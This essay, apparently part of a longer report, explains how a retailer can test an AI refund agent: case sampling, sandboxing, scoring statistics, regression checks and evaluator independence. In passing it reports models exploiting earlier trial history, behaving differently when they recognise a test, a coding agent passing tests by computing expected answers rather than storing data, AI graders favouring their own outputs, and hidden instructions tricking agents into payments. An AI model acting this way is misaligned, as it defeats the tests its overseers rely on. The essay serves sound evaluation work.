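The evaluator begins with past cases, drawn at random from a full year so they include the returns after Christmas. Each case should contain only what the agent would receive, not the clerk's neat summary. Someone replaces names and card numbers consistently across the records, so each order still matches its customer.

A random sample of 400 cases may include no attempted fraud and no lost payment confirmation. The evaluator therefore adds rare and costly cases like these and reports them separately, because including them in the agent's overall success rate would give them far more weight than their share of the shop's actual cases.

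People who know refunds then decide the right result for each case. The decision in the old file is a useful starting point, but the clerk who made it may have been wrong or in a hurry. Two experienced clerks can judge each case independently and take their disagreements to a manager. These disagreements often reveal a rule nobody had written down, and some cases will have two acceptable answers.

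Next, the agent needs a safe place to work. The evaluator, usually with help from the IT department, copies the order database and sets up a simulated payment system that accepts the same commands as the real one but moves no money. If a live connection is left in the copy, the agent could pay real customers. Every case must start from the same clean copy. If a refund from the previous run is still in the records, the agent may rightly refuse to pay it again and fail the test. Red Hat, a software company that sells a platform for such work, mentions that Anthropic caught its model Claude exploiting the history of earlier trials.

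Many refunds require a conversation, so in tests another AI model usually plays the customer. It receives a goal, some facts and instructions to reveal certain details only if the agent asks. These simulated customers can behave oddly. Cao and colleagues found that τ-bench's simulator sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got a chance to act. In some cases the agent then passed by accident. A clerk who reads twenty of the conversations will usually notice if the simulated customers don't sound realistic.

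Programs can score amounts, accounts and limits, while people or an AI grader judge whether an explanation was accurate. The scoring rules need testing too. In τ-bench, some tasks left out legitimate solutions, so one scoring rule accepted what another rejected. Red Hat points out that people can't write complete scoring rules before they have seen some answers, because the answers raise unexpected questions. The evaluator can still fix the pass mark in advance by improving the rules on a practice batch, freezing them, and then running the acceptance test on new cases.

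The vendor should see the practice failures, since only the vendor can fix many of them. It should not see the acceptance cases before the test, or it could tune the agent to them. If the agent runs on the vendor's computers, the cases are hard to keep completely secret, because they pass through those computers during the test. The retailer can use the contract to forbid tuning on the cases, and it can write new ones for each round.

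### AlphaEval

Lu and colleagues built tests in much this way with seven companies, most of which used AI agents in their main business. The researchers spent about a month with each company and met its staff at least weekly. The staff demonstrated their work, and they and the researchers chose a part that could stand alone as a test. The companies' experts then supplied or approved the reference answers and helped write the scoring rules. After three or four rounds of corrections per company, the researchers had 94 tasks.

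The meetings mattered because the companies' first descriptions often left out the hard part. One company that manages clinical-trial data said it needed to convert Word documents into a structured file. This turned out to require identifying the trial's phases, extracting the rules that trigger each visit, matching them to form fields and checking the constraints between them.

The researchers tested 14 combinations of six models and four agent products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Scores run from 0 to 100.

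| Field | Tasks | Example | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology research | 11 | Report on well-funded AI start-ups | 76 | 62 |
| Procurement and operations | 23 | Find the cheapest boards that meet a specification | 88 | 62 |
| Software engineering | 11 | Build a poetry app | 71 | 56 |
| Finance and investment | 22 | Research a market from a business plan | 70 | 56 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 16 | Calculate the dates of trial visits | 50 | 39 |
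| Human resources | 11 | Choose six of 24 applicants to interview | 39 | 30 |

The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 64.4 across the six fields, while the same model averaged 53.5 in Codex. GPT-5.2 scored 39.5 in Claude Code and 54.9 in GitHub Copilot, so no product was best for both models. Smaller differences are less certain. The paper gives the top result a "95%" margin of 1.8 points, but this is one standard deviation over three runs, and a proper 95% margin would be about 4.5 points. Opus 4.6 also graded many of the tasks, which may have biased the scores in its favour.

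The agents often failed in ways that a test of separate skills would miss. In healthcare, one wrong starting date made the dates of all later visits wrong. Investment reports gave a market's size as $50 billion in one section and $80 billion in another. Some sensible analyses scored badly because the company's next system could not read their format.

The low scores in human resources need careful interpretation, because the tests compared each agent's choices with a company's actual interview decisions. An agent that chose better applicants than the recruiters did would have lost marks. The retailer would have the same problem if it treated every past refund decision as correct.

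Lu and colleagues also estimate the value each combination delivers by multiplying its scores by the cost of human labour, which gives $110,000 to $165,000 for the best. This estimate is doubtful because a report that scores 50 may be worth nothing to the person who has to rewrite it.

AlphaEval is good evidence that outsiders and a company's experts can turn real work into repeatable tests. It is weaker evidence for the fourth premise, because the paper doesn't compare the scores with how the agents later performed in those companies. The researchers also say that the companies' software environments were difficult to reproduce. The tested models were current in early 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher.

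The paper includes a survey of 27 companies that make AI products, out of 50 that the researchers invited through a start-up accelerator. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and nine relied on people inspecting a small set of sample cases. Only three had structured test data with automatic scoring, while six, mostly larger ones, compared versions on live users. Seventeen reported low confidence that each update improved the product, and two reported none. Developers did the testing alongside their main work at 19 companies, and only five companies had dedicated testers.

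These firms resemble the refund vendor more than the retailer. The sample is small and includes only start-ups, so it doesn't describe the whole industry. But it suggests that a young vendor may have very little to send when a buyer asks for test results, even if it isn't hiding anything.

### When the agent recognises a test

All of this assumes that the agent behaves in a test as it would with real customers. But a model that can tell someone is testing it, an ability called evaluation awareness, may act differently. It might take more care because it expects someone to read the results, or less care because it has worked out that no real money will move.

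Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the ability directly in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models a total of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the AUROC scale used for the sepsis models, where guessing scores 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

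A model that can identify a test when asked may never raise the question unprompted. The models also often mistook real use for tests, including about half of the real coding sessions in one part of the study. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the distinction between tests and real use inside all six models it examined, since a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only the models' internal activity. This doesn't establish whether the models act on the distinction.

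The evidence is mixed on whether models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews an experiment in which strengthening or weakening this awareness changed models' behaviour on safety questions, though the size and direction of the change varied by model. In another experiment, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. In a third, on reasoning models that anyone can download, such changes had at most small effects on the answers.

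*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case where an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

Much of this research concerns safety and deception rather than ordinary office work, so it gives the retailer little reason to think that an agent would calculate an $80 refund differently in a test. An agent is more likely to behave differently in the tests of authority, personal data and hidden instructions, because they cover behaviour closest to that studied in the experiments and their staged situations are easier to spot.

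An evaluator can remove the obvious clues that a case is a test, such as customers called "Test User", orders all placed on the same afternoon and prices that are all round numbers. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how recognisable a test is and reporting this with the results, and they have published their software. The retailer could rent the model that its agent uses and ask it to separate the test cases from real ones. If the model does this easily, the evaluator should put less trust in a test that finds no problems.

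### Shadow running and samples of live work

In shadow running, the agent works on real cases while the firm records its actions without carrying them out. At the retailer, each new request goes to a clerk as usual and a copy goes to the agent. The agent can read the real order records, but when it tries to issue a refund or send a message, software stores the command and returns an ordinary-looking reply. The clerk settles the case without seeing what the agent did, and the evaluator later compares the clerk's actions with the agent's. Where they differ, an experienced colleague decides who was right, since it will sometimes be the agent.

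Shadow running uses real customers and the retailer's current mix of cases, so it contains fewer artificial clues than a constructed test. It also reveals practical problems, such as missing delivery dates, before they cause any harm. But it shares real customer data with the vendor's system, so the retailer needs the same privacy safeguards as it would after launch.

Conversations are the main difficulty, because the customer is answering the clerk, not the agent. If the clerk asks for the order number when the agent would have asked for a photograph, the customer's next message doesn't answer the agent's question. Shadow running therefore works well for requests that one message can settle and less well for long disputes. Replaying old conversations has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues took real conversations between people and AI models and had a different model rewrite up to the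 last nine messages, but the original model still influenced how much the conversation looked like a test.

The false replies can also reveal to the agent that it is being tested. An agent that issues a refund and then finds no record of it in the customer's account may conclude that something is wrong, or issue it again. The evaluator can keep a temporary record of simulated refunds for the agent to read, but this complicates the system and introduces new errors.

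After launch, the evaluator can draw a random sample of cases the agent has closed and have clerks judge them again. These are real cases, so there is no staged test for the agent to recognise, but as with any monitoring, the mistakes have already affected someone. The retailer could limit the damage by starting with a lower refund limit and a small share of requests.

The sample should come from all closed cases, not from complaints. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, illustrate the difference with self-driving cars. California required companies to report each time a car left automated mode during a test on public roads. People used the reports to compare companies, although the state had not designed them for this and the companies drove different routes in different conditions. A count of refund complaints has similar faults. It rises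 in December because there are more requests, and it misses customers who accept a wrongful refusal without protest.

The evaluator can also compare live samples with the earlier tests. If the agent failed 6% of simple returns in testing but fails 11% of similar ones in service, it may have recognised the tests, or the test cases may have been too easy. Reading the trajectories may show which explanation is right.

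Random samples rarely catch rare events. If four of the month's 40,000 requests contain hidden instructions, a random sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of including any of them. For such cases the retailer still depends on staged tests, which an agent is most likely to recognise as tests.

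## How much testing is enough, and how long a result lasts

Once the retailer has test cases, a safe copy of its systems and scoring rules, it must decide how many cases to run. A few hundred give a fair estimate of how often a common error occurs, but only a loose upper limit on how often a rare one does.

A test on 400 randomly chosen cases can give a rough estimate of how often the agent makes common errors. If the agent gets 86.5% right, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so its true success rate is probably between 83% and 90%, which means about 4,000 to 6,700 failures a month. A retailer that can't accept 4,000 can reject the agent without further testing. But 400 cases are too few to choose between this agent and a rival that gets 89.4% right. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, the retailer would need about 2,000 cases for each agent, or somewhat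 fewer if both agents face the same ones.

### Rare and serious errors

Suppose the agent handles 300 independent cases without a single double payment. If it paid twice with probability *p* on each case, the chance of such a clean test would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make a clean test less than 5% likely. For *n* cases, the highest rate that survives is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

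*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the true rate could still be 1%, or 400 double payments a month. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, or 40 a month, the evaluator needs about 3,000 clean cases. The bound is a cautious upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower.

With one failure the bound is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*. A retailer that wants a bound of 0.1% can require either no failures in 3,000 cases or at most one in 4,750. A good agent is more likely to pass the longer test. An agent that pays twice on only 0.02% of requests, or eight times a month, would pass the 3,000-case test 55% of the time and the 4,750-case test 75% of the time.

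The retailer can often get a much better bound from the same number of cases if it knows what causes the error. Suppose the agent pays twice only when the payment system is slow to confirm, which happens on 2% of refunds, or 800 a month. If the evaluator delays the confirmation in all 300 test cases, a clean result limits the error to 1% of those 800 refunds, or eight a month instead of 400. This works only if the evaluator is right about the cause. The agent might also pay twice when a customer writes in twice, and these tests would miss that.

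The 300 cases must also be independent. If the evaluator writes 30 cases and makes ten copies of each with different names, the agent may handle all ten copies the same way. The test is then worth little more than 30 cases, and the bound is close to 10%.

### Repeated attempts and pass^k

An agent can succeed on a case and fail on the same case an hour later. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) complains that published scores too often rest on a single run. *τ-bench* (2024), the paper behind the customer-service benchmark of that name, proposed a stricter measure called pass^k. This is the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of *k* independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeds on task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, then

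pass^k = average of *p*ᵢᵏ.

Raising the average success rate to the power *k* gives the wrong pass^k unless every task is equally hard. Suppose the agent always succeeds on half the retailer's cases and succeeds 73% of the time on each of the others. Its average success rate is 86.5%, and 0.865⁸ is about 31%. But the agent always passes all eight attempts on an easy case, and does so on a hard case with probability 0.73⁸, or about 8%. The true pass^8 is the average of 100% and 8%, which is 54%.

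The gap can be very large in real tests. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, including refunds and booking changes, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have had about a 0.03% chance of passing any given task 20 times in a row. It did so on 47.5% of the tasks, and succeeded on only about 36% of attempts at the rest. Kimi K3 succeeded on 57.4% of attempts but passed all 20 on only 17.6% of tasks, so its failures were spread across more tasks.

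If an agent fails reliably on one kind of dispute, the retailer can send those disputes to clerks, but no such rule will help if the agent fails occasionally on every kind.

However, pass^k does not predict how many refunds will go wrong. Most customers ask for a given refund once, so an agent with an average of 86.5% will fail about 5,400 times a month whether its failures are concentrated or scattered. *AgentWorld* (2026) treats pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row are all satisfied, but eight users normally bring eight different problems. The measure is also unreliable with few trials. In the paper's example, an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials of one task, and the standard estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, the share of all possible sets of eight trials from those ten that contain no failure. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, pass^8 would be about 17%. With ten trials, the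 estimate can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. Averaging over many tasks gives a sensible result, but the estimate for one task can be far off.

Repeating each test matters more when customers can try again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust. Inconsistency also rewards people who keep trying. If a hidden instruction in a message tricks the agent into paying once in a hundred attempts on average, a fraudster who sends it a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one payment.

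### More cases or more repeats

An evaluator who can afford 1,000 runs could try 1,000 cases once each or 100 cases ten times each. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the formula that decides between them. For *M* cases with *N* attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + *E*[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)]/*N*)/*M*.

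Here τ² measures how much the success probabilities differ between cases, and *E*[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)] is the average variance of a single attempt. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. For the agent that always succeeds on half the cases and succeeds 73% of the time on the others, τ² is 0.018 and the average variance is 0.099.

| Test | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, once each | 100 | 3.4 points |
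| 100 cases, ten times each | 1,000 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 cases, once each | 1,000 | 1.1 points |

*N* does not affect τ², so even unlimited repeats of the same 100 cases would leave a standard error of 1.35 points. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts also can't correct an unrepresentative mix of cases.

New cases are therefore more informative than repeats, but they cost more because experienced clerks must first agree on the right answer to each. A repeat costs only the agent's fee. The retailer might run each case once, then repeat those the agent failed and those where a mistake could do serious harm.

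### When the grader is wrong

So far, every count has assumed that someone correctly recognises a failure. A program can do this for amounts and accounts, but an AI grader that reads the agent's explanations will make mistakes. If *t* is the share of good results it passes, *f* the share of bad results it passes, and *s* the agent's true success rate, the rate it reports is

*q* = *ts* + *f*(1 − *s*).

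Suppose the grader passes 98% of good results and 40% of bad ones. An agent with a true success rate of 86.5% will appear to score 90.2% (0.98 × 0.865 + 0.40 × 0.135). The retailer would expect about 3,900 failures a month and get 5,400.

Solving for *s* gives the correction:

*s* = (*q* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*) = (0.902 − 0.40)/(0.98 − 0.40) ≈ 0.865.

Epidemiologists correct for imperfect disease tests in the same way. To find *t* and *f*, the evaluator has clerks judge a sample of results without seeing the grader's verdicts, then compares their judgments with those verdicts.

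The correction is only as reliable as that sample. If the clerks found just 20 bad results and the grader had passed eight of them, *f* could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. The agent's true rate would then be between 77% and 90%, even with no other source of error. A random sample of results from a fairly good agent contains few failures, so the evaluator should add some known failures from practice runs. The two rates can also change. A new version of the agent that writes more persuasively may get more of its bad results past the same grader.

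A poor grader also loosens the bound from the rule of three. If the grader misses 40% of double payments, the bound after a clean test rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*, and 300 clean cases are compatible with about 670 double payments a month. This is another reason to check payments with a program.

### Setting the pass mark

A single success rate is a poor pass mark because some failures cost much more than others. The retailer can instead put a price on each kind of error and compare the agent's total cost with that of the clerks it would replace. Suppose a clerk costs $4 a request and gets 92% of requests right, while each of two agents costs $0.30 a request. A wrongful refusal costs $90, because the customer loses $80 and sorting out the complaint takes $10 of staff time.

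| | Cost of each error | Clerks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless hand-over | $4 | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Wrongful refusal | $90 | 3% | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| Overpayment | $60 | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| All failures | | 8% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Errors, per request | | $5.70 | $6.35 | $10.09 |
| Handling, per request | | $4.00 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Total, per request | | $9.70 | $6.65 | $10.39 |

Both agents get 86.5% of requests right, but A is cheaper than the clerks and B is dearer. The pass mark is therefore a total cost below $9.70 a request. The retailer should also allow for chance, for example by requiring 95% confidence that the true cost is below the mark. With 400 cases, the standard error of A's cost is about $1.03, so its upper limit is about $8.35 and it passes. (This treats the clerks' figure as exact. If the retailer measured it on a small sample, it should allow for that too.)

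Some errors should not go into this sum. If the retailer has decided that a payment to a stranger's account is intolerable, a saving elsewhere can't make up for it. Such an error needs its own limit, which the evaluator tests with the rule of three.

Setting the prices involves a moral choice about whether to count the customer's loss. If the retailer ignored the customer's $80 and counted a wrongful refusal as $10 instead of $90, the clerks would cost $7.30 a request, A $3.85 and B $3.59. Agent B would go from worse than the clerks to the best of the three. The retailer should therefore fix both the prices and the pass mark before the test. Otherwise, a manager who already wanted B could argue afterwards that $90 was too high.

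An evaluator can also pass an agent after the fact by excluding failed cases or repeating the test. If an agent fails 54 of 400 cases, removing ten of those failures as "unfair" raises its success rate from 86.5% to 88.7%. Repeating the whole test until the agent passes also inflates the result, just as reporting the best of ten runs does for a vendor. The evaluator should therefore set the number of cases and the rules for excluding any of them before the test, along with the pass mark.

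If a test shows that the pass mark was badly chosen, the firm can change it, record why, and run the agent on new cases. Infosys' *Enterprise AI evaluation architecture* recommends recording, for each permission a firm grants an agent, the versions of the test cases and scoring rules, the scores, and who approved the permission.

### What makes a result out of date

A test result applies to the agent system as it was on the day of the test. Some later changes to the system invalidate nearly everything the evaluator learned, while others affect only one or two claims.

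| Change | What it may affect | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| New model under the agent | Almost every result | Repeat the acceptance test |
| New instructions or harness | Any result, including on cases the vendor did not mean to change | Re-run old cases, then try new ones |
| New tool or permission | Limits on authority, personal data, handling of tool failures | Test those claims again |
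| New returns policy | Decisions and explanations, and the right answers to old test cases | Correct the answers, then re-test |
| Different customers or goods | The overall success rate, and sometimes the rate on each kind of case | Recalculate, and check a sample of live cases |

The evaluator may not need a new test when the mix of customer requests changes. If disputes rise from 20% to 30% of requests after Christmas and simple returns fall by the same amount, the retailer's success rate falls by 3.8 points, to 82.7%, although the agent is no worse at either. The evaluator can calculate the new rate from the earlier results for each kind of request. A new test is needed only if the disputes themselves change, for example because the retailer has started selling phones.

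The retailer controls its own policy and permissions, but the vendor can change the model or the instructions without telling anyone. Under version pinning, the vendor keeps a customer on a named version until the customer has tested the next one. This gives the evaluator time, but it can't preserve a version forever. In October 2026 OpenAI retired its GPT-5.5 model from several of its products. A firm that had tested an agent on GPT-5.5 in one of them would have had to move to another model, however good the test results were. For a retailer, the new test would also fall just before the busiest weeks of the year. The contract should therefore require enough notice for a full acceptance test, and the retailer should know which model its agent runs on. Pinning also delays improvements and security fixes, so the retailer shouldn't use it to avoid updates.

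### Testing again after a change

A regression test re-runs old cases after a change to check whether what used to work still does. VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026) recommends turning every incident in live use into a permanent regression test. This is sensible as long as the evaluator reports these cases, like the other rare and costly ones, separately from the random sample.

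Randomness makes regression tests hard to interpret. Suppose the evaluator runs 400 cases twice, with no changes in between, on the agent that always succeeds on half of them and succeeds 73% of the time on the rest. About 79 cases will have a different result the second time, and around 40 will seem to have improved and around 40 to have got worse. Sending the vendor a list of those 40 "broken" cases would waste the vendor's time and the evaluator's.

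*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test to separate real changes from this noise. It ignores the cases whose result stayed the same and compares the number that improved, *b*, with the number that got worse, *c*:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*).

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If an update improves 50 cases and worsens 28, χ² is 6.2 and the update has probably helped overall. If the numbers are 42 and 36, χ² is only 0.5 and there is no sign of a change. Even an update that helps overall may have introduced a new way for the agent to pay twice. In the first example, the evaluator can run each of the 28 worsened cases ten times on both versions to find out whether the update really broke any of them.

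A staged release limits the damage from faults the tests missed. The retailer gives the new version a small share of requests and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the new version pays twice on 2% of the requests it handles. At full scale it would make about 185 double payments in a week. With only 5% of requests, it would make about nine, which is enough for someone to notice and switch back to the old version. Staged release is less effective against rare faults, since an error that occurs once in 2,000 requests would probably not appear at all in that week.

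Some firms automate the decision to release. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. Of the respondents whose firms used autonomous agents, 56% already let agents put some changes into live use on automated test results alone or were building systems to allow it within a year, down from 75% in July. Whether this is safe depends on how accurate the grader is and how easily the firm can undo a change. With a grader that passes 40% of bad results, the retailer would be unwise to let a new refund agent go live without a person reading some of the failures.

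Sampling live cases catches changes that nobody announced. If clerks re-judge 200 randomly chosen cases a week and the agent normally gets 86.5% right, the weekly figure has a standard error of 2.4 points. The evaluator might investigate whenever the figure falls more than two standard errors below normal, to under 81.7%. Chance alone would trigger this about once a year. If the true rate dropped by five points, the sample would usually reveal it within two weeks, after about 900 extra failures. A bigger sample would reveal the drop sooner but take more of the clerks' time.

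Many firms do not seem to check live results for correctness. In a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff by Splunk, which sells monitoring software, more than half could not measure whether the agents that diagnosed their system faults were right, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026). A monitor that records only speed, cost and error messages would not show that a refund agent was refusing valid claims.

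### Agents that passed and then failed

Survey evidence on how well firms' own tests work looks discouraging. In June 2026 VentureBeat surveyed 157 organisations with at least 100 employees for its VB Pulse series. *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that half had released an agent or other language-model feature that passed their internal tests and then caused a failure customers saw. A quarter had seen this happen more than once in the past year.

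The 50% is a share of all respondents, including the 8% that ran no tests before release. Among firms that did test, the share is about 54%. In August the equivalent figure was 61%, from 140 respondents, but with samples this small the difference could easily be due to chance. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

The survey gives only weak grounds for doubting the fourth premise. Half the firms that use tests still have failures, which could suggest that tests are not worth much, but the survey counts firms, not agents. A firm that released 20 features in a year would have a 50% chance of at least one such failure even if each feature had a 3.4% chance of causing one. The survey also leaves out the bad agents that tests stopped and has no useful comparison group of firms that did not test.

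A failure also doesn't prove that the test was wrong. At 40,000 requests a month, the refund agent could pass a test of 300 cases without a double payment and still make hundreds of them a month. Even a far more reliable agent would eventually fail some customer. The retailer should worry if the agent fails much more often than its test predicted, and VentureBeat did not ask about that.

Firms that look harder may also report more failures. In a survey commissioned by Sinch, a communications company, 74% of firms had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent, compared with 81% of those that described their safeguards as fully mature. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports Sinch's explanation that these firms spot failures sooner. That is plausible, but Sinch has an interest in the subject, and firms with mature safeguards may use agents for harder work.

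Still, many firms seem to test too little or test the wrong things. When asked what most reduced their trust in automated tests, 29% of the June respondents chose poor agreement with real-world results, the most common answer. Only 23% monitored whether their agents' live answers were right, while 51% monitored only whether the agents were working, according to VentureBeat. Trust in tests may also depend partly on luck. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of firms that fully trusted automated tests nearly tripled between June and July, mainly because of firms that had not yet had a visible failure.

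More test cases will not help if the test measures the wrong thing. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica, in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed its tests. The agent had stopped storing data and instead calculated each expected answer from a pattern in the test data. More runs of the same test would not have caught this, because nobody had written down that the database must store what users gave it, and the test data was more predictable than real users' data would be.

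The survey is therefore better evidence against trusting a pass result on its own than against in-house testing. The fourth premise holds for common errors, where a few hundred well-chosen cases can give the retailer an estimate that it could not get from the vendor. For rare errors, it holds only if the retailer can run thousands of cases or knows what triggers the error. For both kinds of error, the retailer needs to repeat the test as the agent system changes. The retailer can also check the premise. If its test predicted a success rate between 83% and 90%, a random sample of live cases will show within a few weeks whether that was right.

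## What makes an evaluator independent

The result of a 400-case test depends partly on who runs it. Suppose the refund agent is clearly right on 336 cases and clearly wrong on 44. The other 20 are arguable, such as a refund that one clause of the returns policy allows and another forbids. An evaluator who counts every arguable case as right will report 89%, and one who counts them all as wrong will report 84%. That gap is about three standard errors, and more cases would not shrink it, because each evaluator would judge the new arguable cases as they judged the old ones. The fifth premise is that the evaluator must be independent of both the vendor and the managers who sponsored the purchase.

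### Conflicts with the vendor and with colleagues

The evaluator's conflict of interest with the vendor is usually milder than the one with the retailer, which pays the evaluator's salary. But the evaluator relies on the vendor for trajectories, explanations and quick fixes, and may be lenient with a vendor that has been helpful. Some evaluators will also hope to work for a vendor one day. The retailer can deal with the obvious problems by banning gifts and asking evaluators about any shares in vendors or job offers from them.

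The conflict with colleagues is harder to avoid. If the head of customer service chose the refund agent and promised the board that it would be running before Christmas, a failed test in November would embarrass her, and the evaluator may need her goodwill for years. She has the most reason to want a pass if she gets credit for the launch while another department pays for the agent's overpayments. The conflict is much weaker in a small shop where the owner chose the agent and also pays for its mistakes, though owners also dislike learning that they bought the wrong thing.

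The fifth premise leaves out people who want the agent to fail. The clerks who judge the test cases may expect to lose their jobs if it passes, so they might rule against it in arguable cases. The evaluator can mix the agent's decisions with decisions by other clerks and hide who made each one. This also protects the test from clerks who want to please the head of customer service.

### Three kinds of independence

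The usual definitions come from software engineering. IEEE (2005), an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, describes three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012, its standard for checking software:

- Technical independence: the checkers took no part in developing the software, and they form their own understanding of the problem and of how the software solves it.
- Managerial independence: the checkers belong to an organisation separate from those that develop the software and manage the project. They choose what to test, how and when, and they report to both organisations at the same time without needing anyone's approval first.
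- Financial independence: someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so nobody can cut the tests short by diverting the money.

IEEE then grades five common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who checks the software | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
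| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who attend the same meetings and mainly check that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

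The grades are judgements, and experts disagree about them. *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, rates the modified arrangement lower than IEEE does because the same organisation directs and funds both the developers and the checkers.

"Internal" and "embedded" refer here to the developer's staff, so neither word describes the retailer's relationship with the vendor. According to the National Research Council, even a classical team can come from within the customer's organisation, provided it reports to a part not directly involved in the development. By that standard, the retailer's evaluator can be fully independent of the vendor. But an evaluator who works for the head of customer service and sits in on the project's meetings is hardly independent of the project team.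 The retailer therefore has to assess independence from the vendor and from the project team separately.

The definitions are still in use. In its *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, Malaysia's digital department, Jabatan Digital Negara, cites the 2012 edition of IEEE 1012 for the same three kinds of independence, and asks for independence "both in reality and perceptions". Perceptions matter most when the agent passes, because clerks who think the evaluator was doing the head of customer service a favour will keep rechecking every refund.

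A useful test requires expertise and the standing to change the outcome, as well as independence. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators include all three in their definition of effective challenge in SR 26-2. A statistician from the finance department might be entirely independent of the refund project but not notice that the agent misquotes the returns policy. A junior analyst might find the double payments and report them clearly, but the launch might still go ahead because no senior manager had to respond.

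### Reporting lines, budgets and borrowed tools

An evaluator who reports to a retailer's head of customer service lacks managerial independence from her, however honest she is. She decides which tests come first, reads the report before anyone else and writes the evaluator's appraisal. Moving the evaluator to another department would not help much if she could still ask for changes before the report went out. If the retailer can't change the reporting line, it can at least require the evaluator to send the report to her and the finance director at the same time.

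Funding an evaluator from the project's budget creates a different problem, because the project can take the money back. NASA's Johnson Space Center had a safety and quality office that reported to the centre's director rather than to the Shuttle program. The National Research Council judged it managerially but not financially independent, because part of its funding came from the program. If connecting the retailer's agent to the payment system costs $25,000 more than planned, the easiest money to take is whatever the evaluator hasn't spent. The retailer can remove most of this risk by setting aside a fixed sum before the project begins and giving control of it to someone other than the project manager.

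An evaluator can also lose technical independence by helping to fix the agent. Suppose a practice run shows that the agent pays twice when the payment system is slow. If the evaluator reports this and leaves the fix to the vendor, it stays independent. But suppose the evaluator writes an instruction telling the agent to check the payment ledger before trying again. If the ledger takes an hour to update, the instruction won't work, and an evaluator who assumes that it updates at once will probably build the same assumption into the test. Someone else should test the instruction. The evaluator can still test how the agent handles personal data, which the instruction doesn't affect.

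The vendor's test tools can hide errors in the same way. A simulated payment system that always confirms immediately will never reveal a double payment. IEEE prefers checkers to use their own tools but accepts shared ones where a separate version would cost too much, as long as the checkers test them first. It exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use, such as spreadsheets, from this testing. To test the vendor's software, the retailer's evaluator could plant errors in 20 trajectories and count how many it flags. Even if the software caught all 20, it might still miss up to 14% of such errors, by the same arithmetic as for clean test cases. That may be good enough for sorting cases but not for ruling out payments to strangers.

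### Graders that share a model with the agent

An AI grader has no career at stake, but it may still favour the agent. Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own output above other output that people consider equally good. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied this bias using summaries of news articles. They found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own summaries from those of other models and people. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own work better, self-preference increased correspondingly. Those models are now old, so the study is better evidence that the bias exists than of how strong it is now.

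Shared errors are a separate problem. If the agent misreads a clause of the returns policy, a grader built on the same model may misread it too and approve the refund. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

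*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A grader can therefore favour an agent without recognising its work.

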